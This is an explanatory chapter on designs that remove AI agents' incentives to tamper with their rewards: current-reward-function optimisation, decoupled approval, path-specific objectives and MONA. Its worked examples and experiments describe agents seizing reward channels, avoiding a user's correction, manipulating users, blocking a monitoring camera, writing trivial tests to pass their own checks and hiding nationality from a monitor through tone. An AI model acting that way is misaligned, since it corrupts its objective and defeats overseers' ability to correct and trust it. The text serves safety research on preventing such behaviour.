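An agent that can consult its reward function directly does not have to infer it from evidence. Everitt and colleagues analyse such a design, which they call "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function. The agent may look up the score of any state it imagines, much as the oblivious agent queries its black box, but the function is not hidden. The design removes the motive to tamper with the function by fixing which version the agent uses to score its plans.

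### Two ways to score the same plan

Suppose the agent is choosing an action at step k and its task ends at step m. Let Θ_t stand for the parameters of the reward function in place at step t. A standard agent looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m),

so the function in place at each future step scores that step. A current-reward-function agent maximises

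R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k),

so the function in place now scores every future step.

The difference determines what the diamond-pushing robot does. Suppose its parameters are correct (+1 for a diamond, −1 for a rock), the grid holds one diamond and two rocks, and 20 steps remain. The robot can deliver the diamond, which will then be in the goal area for the last 15 steps, or it can step on the tile that changes θ_rock to +1 and deliver all three objects, which will then be in the goal area for the last 10 steps.

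| Plan | Scored by the function then in place | Scored by the function in place now |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond | 15 × 1 = 15 | 15 × 1 = 15 |
| Flip θ_rock, then deliver everything | 10 × (1 + 2) = 30 | 10 × (1 − 2) = −10 |

The standard robot tampers and the other robot does not. More time would not change this, because each extra step adds 3 to the tampering plan's value in the first column and subtracts 1 from it in the second. The second robot can still reach the tile and predict exactly what stepping on it would do, but it gains nothing from a future in which a different function would reward a goal area full of rocks. It might benefit if its present parameters were different, but those were fixed before it chose its action.

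Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested the idea on a grid modelled on the puzzle game Baba Is You, where words in the grid set the rules and the player can push them. The grid had more rocks than diamonds, and a standard learner soon learned to push the reward word and collect rocks instead. The current-reward-function learner did not move the word, so it earned less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds.

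The learner in this experiment trained one estimate of how many rocks would end up in the goal area and another for diamonds, instead of simulating futures. The current reward word determined which estimate it maximised. This worked because the experimenters knew in advance the two quantities that any reward function in the grid could depend on, but for most real tasks nobody knows all the relevant quantities in advance.

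### Earlier versions of the idea

Everitt and colleagues say Jürgen Schmidhuber was perhaps the first to encounter the problem. His Gödel machine can rewrite its own reward function, so he had it judge simulated futures by its current one.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, reached a similar design by criticising reinforcement learning. He argued that an agent built to maximise a reward signal will alter its environment to get the signal, whether or not it does what its designers wanted. His "observation-utility maximiser" instead has a utility function over its whole history of actions and observations. It predicts the histories that each action might lead to and computes their utilities itself, so there is no reward channel for it to seize.

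Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* proves that an agent able to rewrite itself will never replace its policy if it requires the replacement to score strictly higher by its present utility function. To score higher, the new policy would have to choose better actions at some later point, but the original policy already chooses the best actions according to that utility function. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate and that nothing in the environment can read or write the agent's program. If other parties can read the program, the agent may have reasons to change it that the proof doesn't cover.

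These results cover changes to the reward function but not to the information it receives, so they do not by themselves rule out an agent using Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

### The case against relying on locks

Designers could instead isolate or encrypt the reward function. Everitt and colleagues do not expect such protections to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves inside the game. A capable agent could in principle use the bug to rewrite the score. An agent that gains nothing by changing its reward function would have no reason to use such a bug this way, however capable it became.

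This is an expectation about future agents, not a theorem. It also doesn't justify leaving the reward function unprotected, because an agent without a motive to tamper can still damage the function by accident, and the design does not stop other people or programs from changing it. The argument counts against designs that rely entirely on blocking the agent's access for safety, because the agent still has a reason to look for a way around the block.

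The alternative works only if the agent really chooses actions by the second formula. Everitt and colleagues analyze only the objective that designers give the agent, and set aside the possibility that training produces a model that pursues a different one.

### What happens when the designers want to correct the function

An agent that judges each action by its current reward function may change course whenever that function changes. The robot might push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency and describe two ways an agent can treat it. A "TI-considering" agent takes into account that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has then. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as though its current function will govern all its future actions.

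Suppose the robot starts with the wrong parameters, +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The short route to the rocks crosses the tile where the user stands, and crossing it sets both parameters to their intended values. The robot finishes its delivery with 12 steps left on this route, but with only 8 if it detours around the user.

| Route | Value to a robot that plans for the change | Value to a robot that ignores the change |
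|---|---|---|
| Past the user | 12 × (−1) = −12 | 12 × 2 = 24 |
| Around the user | 8 × 2 = 16 | 8 × 2 = 16 |

The planning robot foresees that after meeting the user it will deliver the diamond, which its current reward function scores at −1 per step, so it takes the detour and gathers rocks. The other robot expects to deliver two rocks whichever way it goes, so it takes the short route, meets the user, and from then on gathers diamonds. Its forecast of 24 was therefore wrong, and the design depends on that error.

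The planning robot therefore tampers by avoiding a correction, even though it never touches a parameter tile. *value learners and wireheading* describes the same conflict in agents whose values change as they learn. Such an agent doesn't wirehead in the usual sense, but it may sabotage its future self if it foresees that self valuing other things. According to the discussion under the post, people call this forward thinking when they side with the earlier self and self-sabotage when they don't.

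Everitt and colleagues say that the choice depends on whether designers care more about protecting the reward function from accidents or about being able to change it. If the function may well be wrong, the robot that ignores changes looks much safer, but it is indifferent rather than cooperative. It met the user only because the user was in its way. If the user had stood in a far corner, the robot would have gathered rocks until the end. If a parameter tile had lain on the shortest route to a diamond, it would have walked over the tile just as readily. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their learner in the experiment with movable words could switch to collecting rocks if it accidentally pushed the reward word.

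The proofs that these robots lack other motives rest on assumptions about the reward function:

- The function is private, which means that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect it, the agent may want to rewrite it to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate.
- It scores states of the world and takes no account of which function is in place. A function that awarded points for θ_rock being +1 would give the robot a reason to visit the tile.
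- Changes to the function reveal nothing about how the world will develop. Otherwise an agent might change its function to see how the user reacts and learn something useful from the reaction.

Under the first two assumptions, the robot that ignores changes to its reward function has no reason to influence it. The planning robot needs all three assumptions, and they guarantee only that its sole motive for influencing its reward function is to preserve it. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions will hold only partly in many settings.

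The robot that plans for changes to its reward function is also harder to build. It has to start from the last step, work out what it would do there under each possible reward function, and then reason backwards one step at a time. A robot that ignores changes only has to simulate each policy and score the result with its present reward function. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent takes next, may naturally take changes into account, while Q-learning, which learns from the best action available, may naturally ignore them.

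An agent that learns its reward but cannot steer the learning has an advantage here, because it can expect its objective to become clearer and prepare for several possibilities. On the same grid, a robot that tries to infer the user's intentions goes to the user as soon as it can, if it knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy. It may also avoid side effects that a later version of its objective would penalize. But it may disregard a correction it wrongly judges uninformative, or press people for answers in unwelcome ways.

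Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent would learn its reward function by a process it cannot steer, and would ignore the prospect of changes to that process. If the learning went wrong, the designers could replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function. The agent would have no reason to resist the replacement, and afterward it would behave like the robot that ignores changes.

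### Falsified observations

A robot with no incentive to change its reward function may still feed it false inputs. If the function scores what the camera shows, a picture of a diamond taped to the lens scores as well under the present function as under any later one. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The agent has less incentive to do this when it shares a camera with the reward function, because it needs accurate pictures for its own decisions. With separate cameras, the agent can obstruct the reward function's camera without affecting its own.

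One remedy is to let the reward depend on the full history of actions and observations instead of only the latest observation. The history contains the robot's visits to the tile that adds fake diamonds, so the function can withhold reward after them. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, because the function could give reward only while the agent follows that policy. In their grid, it would reward taking one step up, one step right, and then stopping. They admit that this is of little practical use, since a designer who knew the policy could program it directly. Designers need a function that rewards success however the agent achieves it, which the proof does not supply.

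Rewards based on history don't solve the original problem either, because once the robot replaces its reward function, it no longer receives penalties from the old one. Designers would also have to score the robot's plans with its current reward function.

The other remedy is to compute reward from the agent's belief state, the summary of its history that an agent keeps when it plans with a predictive model. The belief state might hold a probability for each possible position of the diamond. A robot that tapes a fake diamond to its lens still believes that the real one is outside the goal area, so it gets no reward.

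The idea comes from Hibbard, who defined utility on the agent's learned model. In one of his two examples, the agent tries to predict the position of an observable switch, which takes a new random position every four steps. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its guess matches the switch in its learned model. It can also use a delusion box. With the box off, it is right on three of every four steps and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

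An agent of this kind needs accurate observations to act well by its own standard, which gives it a reason to avoid the box. But Hibbard notes that in a world without chance, an agent that has learned a perfect model no longer needs to observe anything, so it loses nothing by using the box.

Everitt and colleagues set out what a reward based on beliefs requires:

- The reward function must interpret the belief state correctly. One predictive model might encode 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another might encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A function written for the first would reward the opposite behaviour under the second.
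- The agent must have no motive to change its predictive model. As with the reward function, an agent that ignores the prospect of such changes has none, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. An agent that plans for them may try to preserve the model, even against useful retraining.
- Observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is going well. A model trained to predict observations has no reason to represent anything that never affects them.

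The grid with fake diamonds meets the last requirement because of an unusual rule under which a fifth fake clears all the others from the lens. A model that keeps track of the real diamonds can therefore predict what the camera will show afterwards.

The first requirement is likely to be the hardest for a large learned model. Hibbard's designers would write a specification, such as a person's name and photograph, and an algorithm would search the agent's learned model for a matching structure. If nothing matched, the agent would fail or keep searching. *The Pointers Problem* argues that this step is a greater conceptual difficulty than the content of the values. People's preferences depend on latent variables, which are things in their picture of the world that they infer but never observe directly. An AI system's model may predict its observations well without containing the same variables.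 A reward function could then misinterpret some of the agent's belief states, and the agent could score well by entering those states.

### An agent that is unsure of its own utility function

So far the robot could look up the score of any state. Designers who cannot write down what they want cannot give it such a function, and may want to leave the robot uncertain and let it learn. Dewey allowed for this by giving his agent a pool of possible utility functions, with probabilities that depend on its history. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss the resulting problem under "Stable pointers to value" in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they act on.

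Abram Demski uses the term "easy problem" for the form of wireheading that Dewey's basic agents avoid. He objects that an agent that does not know what its utility function would output may regain a motive to influence that output. For instance, an agent whose objective is to satisfy a person may try to make that person easier to satisfy. A follow-up post, also called *The Pointers Problem*, similarly argues that even an AI that has learned well, and whose concepts match ours, may face perverse incentives if it is told to maximise human values it is still uncertain about.

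The diamond robot shows how the motive to manipulate can return. Suppose it thinks a rock in the goal area is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 per step, and it has time to keep one there for 10 steps. It can also ask the user first, with a negligible loss of reward. If it scores futures by its current average estimate, a rock is worth 0 whatever the user replies, so asking is worth 0 and the robot never learns. Asking has value only if the robot accounts for what it will believe after hearing the answer. Half the time it will learn that rocks are good and gain 10, and otherwise it will leave the rock alone, so asking is worth 5. But if it can steer the user into answering "+1" and will take that answer at face value, manipulation is worth 10, so the robot prefers it to asking honestly.

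Everitt and colleagues describe the first half of this dilemma in their notes on how to program such agents. They warn against forming a best guess of the intended reward function and scoring simulated futures with it, because this produces an agent that ignores what it will learn.

Uninfluenceable learning addresses the second half by treating the user's words as evidence about an intended function that the agent cannot affect. A robot that knows it has steered the user's reply learns nothing from it. Rocks are still worth 0 on average, and the manipulative plan is worth 0, compared with 5 for an honest question. The robot's only remaining reason to influence the user's answers is to make them more informative.

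This works if the robot has a single consistent model of how people's answers relate to their intentions. If it predicts answers with one model and interprets them with another, it can exploit the difference, as the unconstrained agent in Everitt and Hutter's example did when it jammed its sensor. The model must also be accurate, but the robot never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn the model from data in the usual way and the designers have to supply it. A common choice assumes that people act roughly rationally in pursuit of what they want, but this does not describe answers the robot has tampered with.

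Demski's objection therefore seems correct for agents that maximise whatever their utility function will turn out to be, but it can be answered for agents that treat the function as already settled. Answering it this way loses much of what made current-reward-function optimisation attractive. A robot that must infer the program from people, rather than query a known one, needs a theory of its user, and errors in that theory become errors in its objective.

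### Use in trained systems

No large deployed system seems to use current-reward-function optimisation as Everitt and colleagues define it. The most similar recent proposal is the safeguard that Opryshko and colleagues described in 2026 for the grid with a rock switch. Their learner starts with a rough utility function that its designers trust. Before accepting an update to that function, it predicts how its behaviour would change, and it rejects the update if the new behaviour scores worse under the current function. This learner resembles the robot that plans for changes, so its safety depends heavily on a sound starting function. If that function were wrong, the test could reject the correction.

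Everitt and colleagues expected that developers could convert most model-based algorithms, which predict the results of actions before choosing one, relatively easily. They thought model-free algorithms, which adjust behaviour directly in response to scores, would be harder to convert. Developers usually train language models with model-free algorithms. The scores arrive after the model has acted, and there is no planning step in which the developer could replace a future reward function with the present one.

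## Training that gives no credit for influencing the reward process

Developers using model-free algorithms can still weaken an agent's motive to tamper with its reward by changing which effects of its actions earn credit during training. Decoupled approval, path-specific objectives and MONA all take this approach. The agent may know what produces its reward and be able to interfere with that process, but training is meant not to reinforce the interference.

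### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts with an agent that learns from approval. At each step, a supervisor rates an action, taking its long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to find the action with the highest rating now and can ignore later ratings. Researchers call this myopic optimisation.

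Myopic optimisation does not stop an agent from corrupting the rating it is about to receive. Suppose the diamond-pushing robot can push a diamond into the goal area, which its supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating the robot receives. The robot therefore observes 10 for pressing the button and 1 for pushing the diamond, so it learns to press the button.

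With decoupled approval, the robot draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training uses the rating only to make the action the robot asked about more or less likely. If the robot presses the button half the time, this adds 5 to the average rating whichever action it asks about. The average rating is then 6 when it asks about the diamond and 5 when it asks about the button, so the diamond keeps its 1-point lead.

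The update to the policy's parameters θ is

θ ← θ + α × (δ(s, k) + c) × ∇ log π_θ(k | s).

Here k is the action the agent asks about in state s, δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true rating, c is the corruption, and α is the step size. Moving θ in the direction of the last term makes k more likely. Because the agent draws k independently of the action it carries out, the average effect of the corruption is the average of c multiplied by the average of ∇ log π_θ(k | s). The second average is always zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so the expected update is the same as with uncorrupted ratings.

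Let θ be the robot's log-odds of pushing the diamond, and suppose both actions are equally likely. If the robot asks about the action it takes, the expected update, leaving out α, is −2.25, so it presses the button more often. With decoupling, the expected update is +0.25.

Rating each proposed action before the agent carries it out would provide similar protection, but the supervisor would have to keep pace with the agent. With decoupling, the ratings can arrive later. The supervisor also only needs to know that pressing the button does nothing useful, not that it corrupts ratings.

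The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, and single out "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the rating only when the agent asks about those same actions. Suppose the button adds 10 only when the robot asks about the button, and the robot presses it with probability q. A question about the button then brings 10q on average, compared with 1 for the diamond. Training therefore discourages pressing the button when q is below 0.1 and reinforces it when q is above 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suggest their guarantee might still hold if such actions are rare enough, but leave the proof to future work.

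### Tampering with ratings in a 3D world

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores feedback in physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents the current feedback value, so an agent can change it by pushing or throwing a block. In the main task, small apples worth 1 lie in a large room, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

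| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

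The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks but still disturbed them in 6 per cent of episodes. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval matched this rate, so its remaining tampering may have been accidental. Its return was about 7 per cent lower.

Myopic approval alone produced most of the improvement, reducing tampering from 78 to 18 per cent in the policy-gradient version. Agents trained this way threw a block if they came across one on the way to an apple, but they did not go looking for the blocks. Decoupling removed most of this opportunistic tampering.

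Penalising detected tampering did not work. The agent learned to alternate between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off.

In the experiment, the ratings for decoupled approval came from a very good supervisor, a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards. Training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. A human supervisor would also have to imagine the results of actions the agent did not take in order to judge them.

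The independence the proof relies on is easy to lose. An agent's policy changes during training, and when the agent presses the button often, it also asks about it often. Inflated ratings then tend to coincide with questions about the button, even though the questions do not cause the inflation. Uesato and colleagues demonstrated this with Q-learning in a two-action environment with the same ratings and corruption as the robot example. Without a correction, only 15 of 100 runs favoured the right action more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 98 runs when updates were made larger for actions the agent seldom asked about.

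### Path-specific objectives

Decoupled approval protects ratings, but an agent may also gain by changing other things that affect its reward, such as what its users want. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more general method. Designers identify the "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. Training then counts only the effects on reward that do not pass through those parts.

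Suppose a news service chooses today's articles and earns a reward for each click tomorrow. A causal diagram of the choice has two routes to the reward:

- Articles → visits → clicks: readers who liked today's articles come back.
- Articles → preferences → clicks: today's articles change what readers want to click on.

The designers are happy for the service to earn loyalty, but they treat preferences as delicate. Clicks equal visits multiplied by the click rate, which depends on preferences. The designers also choose a balanced selection of articles as the default action.

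| Articles | Visits | Click rate | Clicks | Clicks at the default click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (default) | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Better researched | 12 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Sensational | 8 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 4 |

An ordinary agent chooses the sensational articles, but a path-specific agent chooses the better-researched ones because it scores every option using the preferences readers would have developed under the default. This removes the arrow from articles to preferences in the diagram, so the agent has no reason to influence readers' preferences.

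The method needs a causal model because the bottom row of the last column describes readers who visit as if they had seen sensational articles but click as if they had seen balanced ones. No record of real readers contains that combination, so the designers have to calculate it. Over several steps, visits also shape preferences, so they affect later clicks both by a route that training gives credit for and by one that it does not. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone cannot separate such effects, however much data they produce. Designers need further assumptions or a simulator they trust.

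When designers cannot simulate the default, Farquhar and colleagues suggest either using a rule for how the delicate state usually changes or holding that state at its present value. They show that several other methods fit the same framework. For example, current-reward-function optimisation holds the reward function at its present value, and decoupled approval uses the agent's policy as the default but draws a separate action from it.

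The designers also have to list the right delicate variables. Suppose sensational articles also make people check the site compulsively, and so bring 15 visits instead of 8. If the designers listed only preferences, sensational articles would score 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 and score highest again. If they listed visits too, every option would score 5, and the agent would have no reason to find good articles. Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision, and they acknowledge that real situations are not already divided into clear variables.

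Even with the right list, removing a motive does not prevent side effects. In a small test environment, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. A path-specific agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. When Farquhar and colleagues made 10 per cent of this agent's actions random, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

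Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommendation system whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Path-specific training slowed the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Preferences still drifted, because accurate recommendations reinforced existing tastes and even random ones had some effect. They conclude that the method is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They think this assumption may be reasonable for a reward program that designers can isolate, but hard to prove in general.

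### MONA

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", needs neither a causal model nor a list of delicate variables. It withholds credit for everything that happens after the current step. Sebastian Farquhar was also the lead author of this later proposal, by a team at Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train the agent to choose the action a in state s with the highest

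r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. MONA uses r_A in place of the expected future rewards that an ordinary agent would add to r_I. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

Suppose a tampering plan takes three steps to prepare and brings a large reward on the fourth. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes credit for that reward back to all four steps, making each more likely. With MONA, only the fourth step gets the credit, and an overseer must approve each of the first three on its own merits. An overseer who sees no use for a step has no reason to approve it, even without recognising it as preparation for tampering.

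Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove a matching result. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it can have reason to control the next state and the reward and approval for that action, but not later states or rewards. An ordinary agent can have reason to control later states and rewards too.

### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on sensor tampering in a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, usually a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row monitors the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in or after 50 steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. If it first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can get both boxes into the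 hole and receive the reward twice.

Suppose the agent can deliver one box in 6 steps, or block the camera and deliver both in 20. The intended plan earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the tampering plan earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so an ordinary agent tampers.

To simulate an overseer's approval, Farquhar and colleagues calculated how much a policy that did the task as intended would still earn from each state. A step towards the hole leaves the agent 5 steps from finishing the intended task, so it scores −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94. If a step towards blocking the camera leaves the agent 7 steps from finishing, it scores −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92. The MONA agent therefore heads for the hole, although the approval contains no penalty for blocking the camera.

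The first tests used an exact planning algorithm and varied the agent's horizon, the number of future steps it took into account. The agent learned to block the camera with longer horizons, but not with a horizon of one step, which is MONA. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with large errors they could find a horizon that gave good performance without tampering. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but it tampered less than with very noisy approval.

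The safe horizon depended on how hard the tampering was. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it could plan further ahead without learning to block it. This is of limited help to designers, who usually do not know how many steps the easiest tampering plan takes.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data they released. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the networks tampered 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, the rates were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent.

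Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA worked only by keeping the agent from discovering the camera trick. They began training from a policy that always tampered. Training with MONA removed the tampering and taught the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn that behaviour from scratch, so MONA's effect did not depend on preventing the discovery.

The near-perfect result is due in large part to the simulated overseer, whose estimates came from a complete solution to the task. Nobody will have such a solution for the tasks where MONA is supposed to be most useful.

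### Two tests with language models

The other two settings each had two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same scores for each step. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also gave the first step credit for the second step's score.

In the coding experiment, the model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the solution. A separate model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The solution's score depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for long code. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

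After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was writing trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote ten identical tests using an already sorted list, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It scored lower in training than the ordinary model but did better on reliable tests that neither model had seen. These differences appeared across ten training runs of each method.

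In the second test, which was about concealed information, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The model received 1 point for matching the rewarded decision and −1 for a mismatch, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

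The ordinarily trained model exceeded this limit while avoiding the monitor's penalties. The data was biased towards Welsh applicants, and the model described their finances more favourably than identical finances from English applicants, then based its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference. Training did not reward it for encoding nationality in the summary, because the summary earned no credit for the later decision.

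In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues expected two models bidding in a series of auctions to learn to collude under ordinary reinforcement learning. The models tried various ways of coordinating but settled on competitive bidding, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents collusion.

### The cost of an overseer's foresight

Along with harmful plans, a MONA agent gives up useful plans whose value the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it a low score.

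The size of the loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if its approval scores equal the true long-term value of each action under that policy. If the scores reflect what an expert would go on to achieve after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. These results assume perfect optimisation and measure performance by the specified reward, which may be flawed. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for agents much more capable than those of January 2025. They did not recommend it for the systems of that time because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

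A developer might try to recover some performance by basing approval on actual outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which training no longer changed, and scored the summary by the copy's decision. The model soon learned to express nationality through the summary's tone, which influenced the copy's decisions. This removed MONA's protection, even though the agent still optimised only one step at a time.

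In MONA, approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. The safest approach the MONA paper describes is for overseers to predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve only steps that would help, but this is very restrictive. The paper usually favors having overseers predict how useful a step will be if the agent continues. A prediction market could make better forecasts, but its traders might predict a high score without objecting to how the agent gets it. If overseers wait for the real outcome and calculate approval from it, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

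Heath, an independent researcher, began to test less reliable overseers in Camera Dropbox in March 2026. Some of his overseers calculated the approval score as the difference between two trained classifiers' estimates, one of the probability of the intended behaviour and the other of the probability of tampering. With the best of these overseers, the agent never tampered, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

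This is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe. Heath's run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he attributes the poor performance to too little training. An agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to learn a longer plan that involves blocking the camera. His classifiers learned from examples labelled as tampering, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer cannot identify tampering.

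### Tampering within a single step

MONA does not prevent tampering that is rewarded immediately. In the coding test, the model could still write a program that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. In Camera Dropbox, an agent that found the camera already blocked and the second box one push from the hole would gain a point by pushing that box in. A MONA agent also has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

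Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They expect this to severely constrain very capable agents, since a single step might do serious damage. For example, a coding agent could, in one step, write a program that carries out a long tampering plan when it runs. Uesato and colleagues raise the same concern about high-level actions that set off a long sequence of smaller ones.

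Designers could combine MONA with decoupling by asking the overseer about an action other than the one the agent takes. In REALab, decoupling reduced tampering from 18 to 6 per cent in agents that were already myopic, which is encouraging. But decoupling only protects against actions that corrupt the overseer's answers, so it would not help if the overseer honestly mistook a program with hard-coded answers for a real solution and approved it.

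Farquhar and colleagues also stress that MONA removes an incentive created by reinforcement learning but does not guarantee how the trained model will behave. A model may still plan several steps ahead because of something it learned earlier, or pursue goals that this training did not reward. The late o3 checkpoint, for instance, seemed to have acquired a general tendency to satisfy graders before it reached the test tasks. MONA did remove a tampering habit in Camera Dropbox, but that habit belonged to a small network trained on a single grid. No one has tested whether MONA could remove a language model's broader tendency to seek reward.
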